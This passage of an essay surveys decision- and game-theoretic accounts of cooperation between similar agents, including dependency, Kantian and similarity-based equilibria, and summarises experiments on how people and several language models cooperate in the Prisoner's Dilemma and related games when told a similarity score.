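In the last row, Ann cooperates 80% of the time. When she cooperates, Bob cooperates 90% of the time, so her expected payoff is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. When she defects, he cooperates 40% of the time, so her expected payoff is 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6, which is also 1.8. The three rows belong to a continuous family of equilibria that runs from mutual defection, with a payoff of 1, to mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 2.

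At the two ends of the family, one act has probability zero, so calculating its conditional payoff would require dividing by zero. Spohn therefore approaches each equilibrium through distributions in which every outcome is possible, using a small probability ε that shrinks to zero. For mutual cooperation, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, with only a vanishing chance of a mismatch. In the limit, Ann expects 2 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. For mutual defection, each player cooperates independently with probability ε, so Ann expects 2ε from cooperating and 1 + 2ε from defecting. Both outcomes are dependency equilibria, because the definition allows any dependence between the choices, including none. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that, under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game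 with two options each is also a dependency equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are fairly easy to compute because linear inequalities define them. Dependency equilibria require polynomial equations even for two players, and *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn's warning that computing them "seems to be a messy business". With more players, some choices may depend on each other while the rest are independent. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) represents this with a graph of who depends on whom. The concept ranges from Nash equilibrium, where no choices depend on each other, to dependency equilibrium, where all of them may.

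The joint distribution shows how strongly the choices depend on each other but not why. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), Spohn proposes that the players' actions influence each other in a causal loop, which appears as a common cause when the model leaves out the players' deliberation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies dependency equilibria to agents that have never interacted, whose choices depend on each other because their decision procedures and situations are similar.

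A causal theorist will accept the conditional payoffs if Ann's deliberation influences Bob's. If their deliberations are merely similar, the causal theorist will say that Ann should assign the same probability to Bob cooperating whether she cooperates or defects. In the last row of the table, Bob cooperates 80 per cent of the time overall, so Ann would expect 1.6 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. On this view, both players make a mistake in what Spohn presents as an equilibrium.

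### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer reached a similar result in 2010 without using probabilities. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as one in which everyone takes the action that would be best for each of them if everyone took it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore cooperate, and the reasoning is close to Hofstadter's.

The definition doesn't suit players who differ or who choose amounts, since the same contribution may be easy for one and ruinous for another. For such players, Roemer proposed multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would prefer all players to scale their contributions by the same factor.

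Suppose that Ann and Bob contribute to a shared garden. Each unit that either contributes is worth 1 to both of them, and contributing *x* units costs the contributor *x*²/2. Ann's own best choice, whatever Bob does, is 1 unit, because a further unit would cost her more than the 1 it brings her. If both contribute 1, each gets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. A Kantian Ann asks instead what would happen if both contributions changed by a factor *r*. Her payoff would be

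*r*(*x*_A + *x*_B) − *r*²*x*_A²/2,

and she has no wish to change anything if this is highest at *r* = 1, which requires *x*_A + *x*_B = *x*_A². The same condition for Bob is *x*_A + *x*_B = *x*_B². Both conditions hold if each contributes 2, and each then gets 4 − 2 = 2. They also hold if nobody contributes anything, because zero times any factor is still zero.

This reasoning causes problems when only one player uses it. If Bob still contributes 1 unit, Ann's condition becomes *x*_A + 1 = *x*_A², so she contributes about 1.62.

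| | Ann contributes | Bob contributes | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is Kantian | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both are Kantian | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Only Ann is Kantian | 1.62 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.12 |

Bob does better by exploiting a Kantian than by being one, but Ann can protect herself by changing what she multiplies. If she counts only the part of each contribution above 1 unit, Bob's counts as zero. Her test then leads her to contribute 1 unit as well, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians who count this way can still contribute 2 each, although 1 each now passes the test too. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that whether Kantians survive among free riders depends on both the Kantian rule and the reference point.

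*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) shows that describing the same actions on a different scale can change which outcome is an equilibrium. For example, everyone giving 10 per cent more has a different result from everyone keeping 10 per cent less. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) finds that players who start with unequal wealth can have directly opposed interests in the choice of scale. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) concludes that the question changes from whether people can cooperate to which form of cooperation they should choose.

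In the simple version, as *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) describes it, each player optimises as if all the others would do exactly what she does, though she need not believe that they will. Roemer's rule is a norm, so Ann can follow it while knowing that Bob is a stranger whose contribution won't vary with hers. A causal theorist will reply that if Bob contributes 2, Ann gets 2.5 by contributing 1 and only 2 by matching him. The rule can survive that objection as a moral rule, but it then no longer shows that cooperating serves Ann's own interest. For that, she would need some reason to think that Bob's choice varies with hers.

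### How similar is similar enough

Exact copies are an extreme case, but how alike two agents must be for an evidential reasoner to cooperate depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, Ann gets 2 if Bob cooperates, plus 1 if she defects. Cooperating therefore lowers her payoff by 1, and it is worth doing only if it raises the probability that Bob cooperates by enough to make up for that loss.

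Let *b* be the copying probability. With probability *b*, Bob's choice moves with Ann's. Otherwise he does what he would have done anyway, which is to cooperate with some probability *p*. Ann expects

cooperating: 2*b* + 2*p*(1 − *b*)

defecting: *b* + (1 + 2*p*)(1 − *b*)

The difference is 2*b* − 1, so cooperating is the better choice when *b* is above 1/2. Bob's behavior when he isn't copying doesn't affect this result, because *p* cancels out.

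Let *q* be the match probability, the chance that Bob does the same as Ann whichever act she chooses. Her expected payoff is 2*q* from cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, from defecting, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/4. In the middle row of the table of dependency equilibria, *q* is exactly 3/4, so both acts have the same expected payoff.

The two thresholds describe the same strength of connection. If Ann switches from defecting to cooperating, the chance that Bob cooperates rises by *b* in the first description and from 1 − *q* to *q*, or by 2*q* − 1, in the second. The threshold in both is a rise of one half. If cooperation is worth more, a weaker connection is enough. In Lewis's version, where each player can take a thousand dollars and has a million at stake, *b* need only exceed 1/1000, which corresponds to his figure of 0.5005 for *q*.

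A statement such as "Bob is 75% similar to you" therefore tells Ann very little until she knows what the number measures.

| What "75% similar" means | Ann expects from cooperating | Ann expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Bob copies her 75% of the time and otherwise defects | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Bob copies her 75% of the time and otherwise cooperates | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Bob matches her 75% of the time, whichever act she chooses | 1.50 | 1.50 |
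| Bob agreed with her on 75% of earlier questions but now tosses a coin | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At 60 per cent, she should cooperate if the number is *b* and defect if it is *q*. Kundu and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote instructions for language models. They first told each model that it was a given percentage similar to its opponent, and the models interpreted this in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both came from the same distribution. Even with a more careful wording, most models that calculated an expected payoff assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, which is close to the *b* reading. A few assumed that the partner would do the opposite of whatever they did, which is the *q* reading.

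A record of past agreement isn't enough to estimate *b*. Two strangers who always defect agree 100 per cent of the time, although *b* is zero. Ann would need to know how often Bob cooperates when she does and how often he cooperates when she defects, and she can't learn this from a history in which neither ever changed their choice.

A causal decision theorist accepts this arithmetic if Bob is a machine that reads Ann's move and copies it with probability *b*, but objects to using the same numbers when Bob's choice is merely correlated with hers.

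### Policies that react to a measure of difference

Ann and Bob can also make the connection causal by making each player's action depend on how alike they are. In earlier work, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. It is an equilibrium for both players to submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", because anyone who submits a different program gets defection in return. But agents can rarely read each other's code, and full transparency also allows many other equilibria.

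Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, replace the code with a single number. Their game proceeds in four steps.

1. Ann and Bob each submit a policy that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them.
2. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, usually with some random noise.
3. Each policy chooses an act in response to its number.
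4. Ann and Bob receive the payoffs.

The simplest policies cooperate if the number they receive is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. This number measures the difference between the two policies. It is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If Ann's threshold is 1/2 and Bob's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Ann's policy then cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. Bob's cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

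If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*. Her policy becomes stricter by *d* and the gap widens by *d*, so she defects with probability 2*d* and gains 2*d*. Bob's policy is affected only by the wider gap, so he defects with probability *d*, and she loses 2*d* as a result. With the usual payoffs she breaks even, so she has no reason to change her threshold or to keep it. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and exploiting a cooperator were worth 4, she would lose 3*d* from Bob's defections, more than the 2*d* she gains from her own.

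Full cooperation is one of many equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with this noise, the players are in equilibrium whenever their thresholds are equal and between 0 and 1, or neither threshold is above 0. At a common threshold *t*, each policy cooperates with probability *t* and each player gets 1 + *t*, so every payoff from 1 to 2 is possible. If the noise instead follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the usual ones, the common threshold can't be above the curve's peak, so the policies cooperate at most half the time and neither player gets more than 1.5.

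Any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. With the usual payoffs, for example, Ann might always cooperate while Bob cooperates only two-thirds of the time, which gives her 4/3 and him 7/3. This requires an odd measure, under which the two players' different policies count as alike and two copies of Ann's policy count as different.

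More natural measures of how much two policies differ rule such results out. Oesterheld and colleagues consider measures that treat both players alike, are lowest for copies, and give little information when the policies are far apart. With these measures, in symmetric games with the additive structure of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium must give both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. Otherwise, the player who gets less could do better by submitting a copy of her partner's policy. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though a worse one.

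Learning to reach a good equilibrium is a separate problem. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies does well against its own kind, but the best reply to nearly any other policy is to defect. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns improving against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended up near mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but less after training against each other.

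A causal theorist can accept all of these equilibria, because Ann's choice of policy changes the number that Bob's policy receives and so causes it to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this avoids the philosophical dispute, since the people who submit the policies are playing an ordinary game. The objection returns if Ann's policy can change its choice after receiving its number. By then Bob's policy has its number too, and defecting earns 1 more whatever Bob's policy does. The scheme therefore needs binding policies and a measure that both sides can trust.

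### Between Nash and the best common strategy

In the equilibrium concept that Kundu and colleagues propose, players take their similarity into account directly when they consider changing strategy, without submitting policies. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game plays strategy *s*, and Ann considers switching to *s*′. She assumes that each other player will also switch to *s*′ with probability *b* and will otherwise stay with *s*. If no player expects to do better by switching under this assumption, *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium.

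When *b* is 0, nobody switches with her, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone switches with her, and only the best common strategy is an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the values in between. If both players cooperate, switching to defection gives Ann *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, which is more than the 2 she gets now only if *b* is below 1/2. If both defect, switching to cooperation gives her 2*b*, which is more than the 1 she gets now only if *b* is above 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2.

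In Hi-Lo, likeness helps more gradually. If both players choose Low, switching to High gives Ann 2*b* instead of 1, so matching on Low stays an equilibrium until *b* passes 1/2. Matching on High is an equilibrium for every *b*. The poor equilibrium in which both choose High with probability 1/3 disappears as soon as *b* is above zero, because Bob may shift with Ann. If she changes her probability of choosing High by *d*, in either direction, her expected payoff rises by 3*bd*². In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3 and switching from hare to stag gives 4*b*, so two hare hunters have reason to switch only if *b* is more than 3/4.

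Exact copies are rare, so it matters how much near-copies can lose. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a game with *n* players who all have the same *b*, no equilibrium can fall short of the best common strategy by more than

*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *R* is the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. If Ann considers switching to the best common strategy, all *n* − 1 others come along with probability *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise she may suffer the worst payoff in the game, but that can't cost her more than *R*. With *b* at 0.9, the bound is 10 per cent of *R* for two players, 34 per cent for five and 61 per cent for ten.

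The bound describes the worst case, and actual games often do better. In one example, three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool, which grows by half and is then split equally, so each contribution returns 1/2 to every player. If Ann contributes, she gets 1/2 back from her own unit and expects *b*/2 more from each of the two others, so she gains by contributing when *b* is above 1/2, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games that meet a mild condition, the best common strategy becomes the only equilibrium once *b* is close enough to 1.

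For some values of *b* there may be no equilibrium. One example is rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 1/2 to both players. Suppose both always play rock. If Ann switches to paper, Bob either switches too, which gives her 1/2 as before, or stays with rock, which gives her 1, so she gains on average by switching. Now suppose both play all three options equally often, which gives each of them 1/6 on average. If Ann switches to always playing rock, she gets 1/2 when Bob does the same and an average of 1/6 when he doesn't, so she again gains by switching. No other mixture is an equilibrium either. For any two options in the mixture, she can gain by moving a little probability from one to the other, in at least one direction. To a first approximation the two directions have opposite effects, so one of them does no harm, and the chance that Bob makes the same move adds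 a little to her payoff. This game has an equilibrium when *b* is 0 and others when *b* is 1, but none in between. Kundu and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists in symmetric games with two players and two options, and in two-player games where the players' payoffs are always equal.

They concede that the concept assumes some evidential reasoning. A causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every value of *b*, including 1. They therefore offer the concept as a description of how language models decide and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would decide that way.

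### Agents that predict themselves

Both approaches take the measure of similarity as given. Meulemans and colleagues instead let agents learn it from experience. In the usual theory of learning agents, an agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own behaviour as separate. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which describes how the agent and everything around it behave. The agent then repeats three steps.

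1. For each act open to it, it works out what it should expect given that it takes that act, and it chooses the act with the best prospects.
2. It observes what happens, including what the other agents did.
3. It updates its beliefs on both its own act and the observation.

Since a universe may contain another agent like itself, its own act can be evidence about what that agent is doing at the same moment. In their main example, two such agents play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma over and over but care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability α that the other runs the same policy. Otherwise it thinks that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same long list. Suppose both have defected for *k* rounds, and let *m*ₖ be the probability that a random policy from the list would have done so. Two copies produce this history with probability *m*ₖ, since one draw settles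 both, and two independent agents produce it with probability *m*ₖ². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other is a copy is now

α / [α + (1 − α)*m*ₖ].

Each agent cooperates once *b*, the probability that the other is a copy, is above 1/2. Suppose *b* starts at α = 0.1, and 60 per cent of random policies would defect in the first round, 30 per cent in both of the first two and 10 per cent in all of the first three. As the agents defect, *b* rises from 0.10 to 0.16, then 0.27, then 0.53, so they defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. But if a fifth of the random policies always defect against a defector, then *m*ₖ, the share that would defect in all of the first *k* rounds, never falls below 0.2. In that case *b* never gets above 0.36, and the agents defect for ever.

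The outcome depends on the prior, so the agents need a reason to choose one. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes will favour those where the agents are copies of each other.

The theorems require a condition called a grain of truth. The agent's beliefs must give some weight to the universe it is actually in, which includes the agent itself. More exactly, there must be a constant *C* above zero such that, for every possible history, the agent's probability is at least *C* times the true one. This condition is hard to meet. If an agent adds its partner's actual policy to the list of policies it considers possible, its own best policy may change. The partner's list may lack this new policy,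 and adding it there may change the partner's policy in turn.

They prove that, under this condition, the agent's predictions converge on the truth as long as it never completely rules out any act. In repeated games where everyone sees all past acts, the agents also get arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses what is best by its own beliefs and nothing that happens ever contradicts those beliefs. The researchers also construct a prior that covers all computable universes and meets the condition, but the agents that use it are idealizations that no one could run as programs. A follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents built on existing AI models converged on stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally.

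In an embedded equilibrium proper, the agents all judge acts that they never take by the same probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows. If this distribution includes only universes in which both twins act alike, defecting means that both defect, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If it treats the players' choices as independent, the equilibria are the Nash equilibria. When all the agents start from the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

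The causal theorist's objection applies to the first of the three steps. An agent that follows causal decision theory would update on what it observes but not on the act it is considering, so it would defect even after becoming sure that its partner was a copy. Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential rule because it makes cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily be made to calculate the effects of an intervention. These are reasons to build or study such agents, but a causal theorist can accept both and still think that the agents choose badly.

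Experience won't settle the disagreement. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an ordinary agent that assigns some probability to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It too ends up cooperating with its twin, because it believes its choice causes the other's. That belief is false, but the two agents always act alike, so neither ever sees what would happen if only one defected. The convergence theorem guarantees correct predictions only about what the agents actually do, and the disagreement is about what would happen if they did something else.

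When agents are also unsure about their rewards, untested beliefs can sustain almost any behavior. An agent that believes any departure from its habits would be disastrous will never depart from them, so it will never find out whether it is right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this more general setting, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. They suggest that agents need to experiment actively, because learning only from the results of their usual behavior may never correct such fears.

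## How people and language models act on similarity

An agent that treats its own choice as evidence may prefer an act because it indicates a good outcome, even if the act doesn't help cause that outcome. Philosophers dispute whether anyone should choose this way, but experiments can test whether people and language models do.

### Signs and causes

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 students hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. They told some students that people who tolerate cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the opposite. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in whichever direction was supposedly a sign of a long life, although changing it would not make them live longer.

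Fairness and liking can't explain this result, because no other player is involved. But it isn't clear that evidential decision theory would recommend what the students did. A student who keeps her arm in the water because doing so is a good sign has a motive unrelated to her health. If she notices that motive, the extra seconds give her no evidence about her health, just as lighting a cigarette gives a smoker no new evidence once she has noticed her desire to smoke. She can take comfort from the extra seconds only if she hides the motive from herself, which is the self-deception in the paper's subtitle.

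The second experiment is closer to a game between similar players. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election, then asked whether they would vote. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a page of old graduate-student notes, the students imagined supporting one of two parties in a country where each party has 4 million supporters and there are 4 million independents. In one theory, the two parties' supporters turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the election. In the other, the independents split evenly and the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

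A single vote has the same effect under both theories, but only the second theory makes it a sign that the voter's party will win. More students said they would vote after reading the second theory.

An evidential reasoner would have good reason for this. If a student's decision to vote is correlated with the same decision by one in 10,000 of her party's 4 million supporters, that makes 400 extra votes. Unlike in the cold-water case, her decision is still evidence about what others will do even when she knows her own motive, because the other supporters face the same question and the theory that persuades her will probably persuade some of them too.

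The students may have been reasoning differently, though. According to Wikisum, those who read the second theory were also more likely to believe that their vote would affect other supporters. That belief is a mistake about causes or wishful thinking, and an evidential theorist doesn't need it. Fairness could also explain the result, because staying at home seems more like leaving the work to others if turnout decides the election. The students also only had to say whether they would vote in an imaginary country, which takes no effort.

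### When the other player's move is known

A Prisoner's Dilemma allows a sharper test. If Ann learns what Bob has done before she chooses, her choice can't be evidence about his, so an evidential reasoner should defect whether he cooperated or defected. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

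This pattern violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Someone who would choose an act if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should choose it when they don't know. For a group, this means that if 10 per cent of people cooperate with a known defector and 20 per cent with a known cooperator, between 10 and 20 per cent should cooperate when they don't know the other player's move, whatever they guess it to be. An evidential reasoner can break the principle without inconsistency, because her own choice is evidence about what the other player will do.

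The next table sets several motives beside what many of the participants did.

| What moves the player | Other has cooperated | Other has defected | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own payoff, with her choice not treated as evidence | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Her own payoff, with her choice treated as evidence | Defect | Defect | Cooperate, if the other is similar enough |
| Fairness, in the sense of repaying like with like | Cooperate | Defect | Depends on what she expects |
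| Strong concern for the other's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| *What many people did* | *Defect* | *Defect* | *Cooperate* |

Fairness explains the switch poorly, since a fair-minded player has most reason to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. Liking the other player doesn't explain it either. With the usual payoffs, cooperating costs Ann 1 and gives Bob 2 whatever he does, so if she cares enough about him to cooperate in one case, she should cooperate in all three.

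Evidential reasoning fits these results, but so does wishful thinking. A player may feel that cooperating helps to bring about the other player's cooperation, but that feeling can't affect her choice once she knows his move. Shafir and Tversky favoured a third explanation, that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. A player who doesn't consider the case in which the other has cooperated won't notice that defecting would then pay her more. They interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way, and also mistakes in Wason's selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. The selection task has no second player whose choice could resemble one's own, so a general difficulty with thinking through cases would explain more of the results than evidential reasoning does.

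Varying how similar the players are would help to separate these explanations. Evidential reasoning makes cooperation depend on similarity, while a failure to think through the cases should occur with any partner. But people also tend to favour those who resemble them, even in ways that have little to do with how they reason. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. An experimenter who finds more cooperation between similar people would need to check whether the effect persists when players know the other's move. If it does, liking is the more likely cause.

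### Nine models and a percentage

With language models, researchers can change the stated similarity and keep the rest of the instructions the same. They also have a clear baseline, since Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not the models reason before answering. In these games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone does badly if all pursue their own gain.

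Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. They called the options A0 and A1, told the model to maximise its own points and asked for a probability for each option. They then added a "twist", which was that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to the model's own. Similarity meant how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". They also told the model that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that both had this information. They tested similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and collected ten answers for each score.

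| Model | No mention of similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches abruptly to full cooperation, by 60 to 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves to full cooperation over several steps, by 60 to 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Reaches full cooperation by 60 to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, then falls to zero |
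| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two options | Cooperates slightly more |

Most of these are smaller or cheaper models because the researchers had to limit costs, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate when the score exceeds 50 per cent if the score is the copying probability *b*, or 75 per cent if it is the match probability *q*. Six of the nine models reached full cooperation at scores roughly in that range. This could be a coincidence, since a model that treated "80 per cent similar" as a hint to be friendly would behave similarly.

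### Signs of calculation

Changing the payoffs distinguishes the two possibilities better, because it moves the thresholds without changing the wording. Kundu and colleagues increased what each player receives when the other cooperates, so that mutual cooperation gave each player 5 points in one version and 10 in another. Cooperating still lowers a player's own score by 1 point, so a much weaker connection between the choices is enough to make it worthwhile.

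| Both cooperate | Defecting against a cooperator | Threshold if the score is *b* | Threshold if the score is *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 55% |

In the two altered games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. These levels are close to the thresholds implied by the *b* reading and far below those for *q*. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the thresholds, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. A model that doesn't calculate anything might cooperate more when the reward for mutual cooperation is larger, but there is no particular reason its choices would stay the same when every payoff is ten times larger.

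More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the calculated answer. The researchers ran it at four levels of reasoning effort, and it shifted from defecting to cooperating most gradually at a low level. At the highest level, it defected below 50 per cent and cooperated above it.

The models' written reasoning supports this. In one run at 60 per cent, Gemini let *p* be the probability that a partner who wasn't copying it would cooperate. It calculated expected payoffs of 1.2 + 0.8*p* for cooperating and 1.0 + 0.8*p* for defecting, and concluded that cooperating was better by 0.2 whatever the value of *p*. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort all the reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent throughout, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared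 in up to 96 per cent of the answers. So these models seem to cooperate to increase their own payoff, not out of anything like fairness or fondness for their own kind.

When the researchers replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the four outcomes, no threshold could be calculated, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The models made up payoffs, usually the standard ones or a rescaled version of them, and then behaved much as before.

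In some runs, models used the same similarity to argue for defecting. At a stated 100 per cent similarity, GPT 5.4 mini argued that defecting was better whichever move the other player made, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. This argument uses similarity only to predict the other player's move, as a causal theorist would. At 60 per cent, Gemma produced both arguments, cooperating in some runs and defecting in another. At exactly 50 per cent, two runs of Kimi calculated that cooperating and defecting had equal expected payoffs, but one cooperated and the other defected on the grounds that this was safer.

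This may also explain Claude's odd peak. In one run at 80 per cent, it compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which are the values on the *q* reading. On that reading, 80 per cent is the lowest score on the scale at which cooperating earns more points. In a run at 100 per cent, it reasoned that an identical player would also recognise the dominant option. Perhaps Claude treated the game as a gamble with known odds at 80 per cent, but at 100 per cent imagined a second player going through the textbook argument.

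### Signs of suggestion

A model that only calculated would respond the same way whether the instructions called two agents 70 per cent similar or 30 per cent different. The wording made little difference to Gemini, but when the instructions said "different" or "dissimilar", Gemma cooperated only at a stated difference of zero and Claude never cooperated. Claude's behaviour changed again when longer instructions attributed the score to a particular test, with cooperation increasing as the score rose and staying high from 60 per cent upwards, without falling at the highest scores. Its behaviour with the original wording is therefore weak evidence that it has a settled view about similar players.

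Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the instructions mentioned a similarity score but didn't reveal it. They may have assumed that two AI agents are probably quite alike. The mention of similarity evidently prompted that assumption, since the models defected when the instructions didn't mention similarity, although they could have assumed the same thing then.

Kundu and colleagues next told the models that the score came from one of seven existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or one of three tests of their own. The supposed source made little difference. A score based on how the two agents had played this same dilemma led the models to cooperate only slightly sooner than most of the others, which included a questionnaire on everyday interests, such as whether one would like to drive a bus.

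Two of the researchers' tests used scores based only on chance, one from coin tosses and the other from dice. In the coin test, an outside process tossed coins for each agent, and the score was the share of tosses that matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as meaningless, though they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100 per cent.

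Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition, but their instructions were partly to blame. After describing the test, they told the model that the other agent's decision-making was *on this basis* a given percentage similar to its own, and repeated that this meant how alike the two agents reasoned. A model could either work out that coin tosses can't show this or take the experimenter's word for it, and those that did the latter may have reasoned correctly from a false premise. In practice, whichever explanation is right, a made-up score can get a model to cooperate with a partner who will exploit it.

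### Larger groups and other games

Similarity had less effect with more than two players. In the three-player game, where players can contribute to a common pool, Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60 per cent or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Gemma cooperated only when similarity was 100 per cent. Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

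Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models held back because the other two players will rarely both contribute. At a score of 50 per cent, the chance that both do is only 25 per cent. But each contribution adds to the payoffs separately in this game, so an evidential reasoner who reads the score as *b* should contribute whenever it is above 50 per cent, as with one partner. The models that held back were either miscalculating or reasoning in some other way.

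In the stag hunt, the models mostly hunted stag when they were given no similarity score, and a low score made them more cautious. A causal decision theorist would accept this caution as ordinary prediction, since a partner who thinks differently is less likely to hunt stag.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they lose 10 each. If only one does, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, they get nothing. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90 per cent of the time, which is the equilibrium mixture. With almost any score, they swerved every time, but at 0 per cent Gemma always went straight. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver would do the opposite, so going straight was safe.

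That is the extreme case of the *q* reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, most models had assumed that an unlike partner follows its own interests. The difference between the two readings matters little at high scores but a great deal at low ones. If two copies of Gemma both believed they had nothing in common, both would go straight and each would lose 10.

### How similar models think they are

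Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar five of the models were. Gemini, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the researchers calculated how often two models gave the same answer. Separately, they showed each model another model's answers and explanations and asked it to rate how similar the two were. They did not show the model its own answers or tell it what the rating was for.

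Nearly all the scores fell between 62 and 99 per cent. The exception was the measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers often differed. The models' own ratings remained high even on this exam. The ratings were lower when the models saw only each other's answers, so the explanations seem to have made the models look more alike. A fluent, step-by-step explanation may seem familiar to any language model, whatever answer it leads to.

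The five models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. The table shows their average payoff, where two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 2 each.

| Benchmark | Score from measured agreement | Score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

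On the hard exam, the models' generous ratings turned almost complete defection into substantial cooperation. The researchers compared average scores with earlier results for other ways of getting models to cooperate. Depending on the test and on what the models saw, scores from the models' own ratings ranked from fourth to a tie for first with enforceable contracts.

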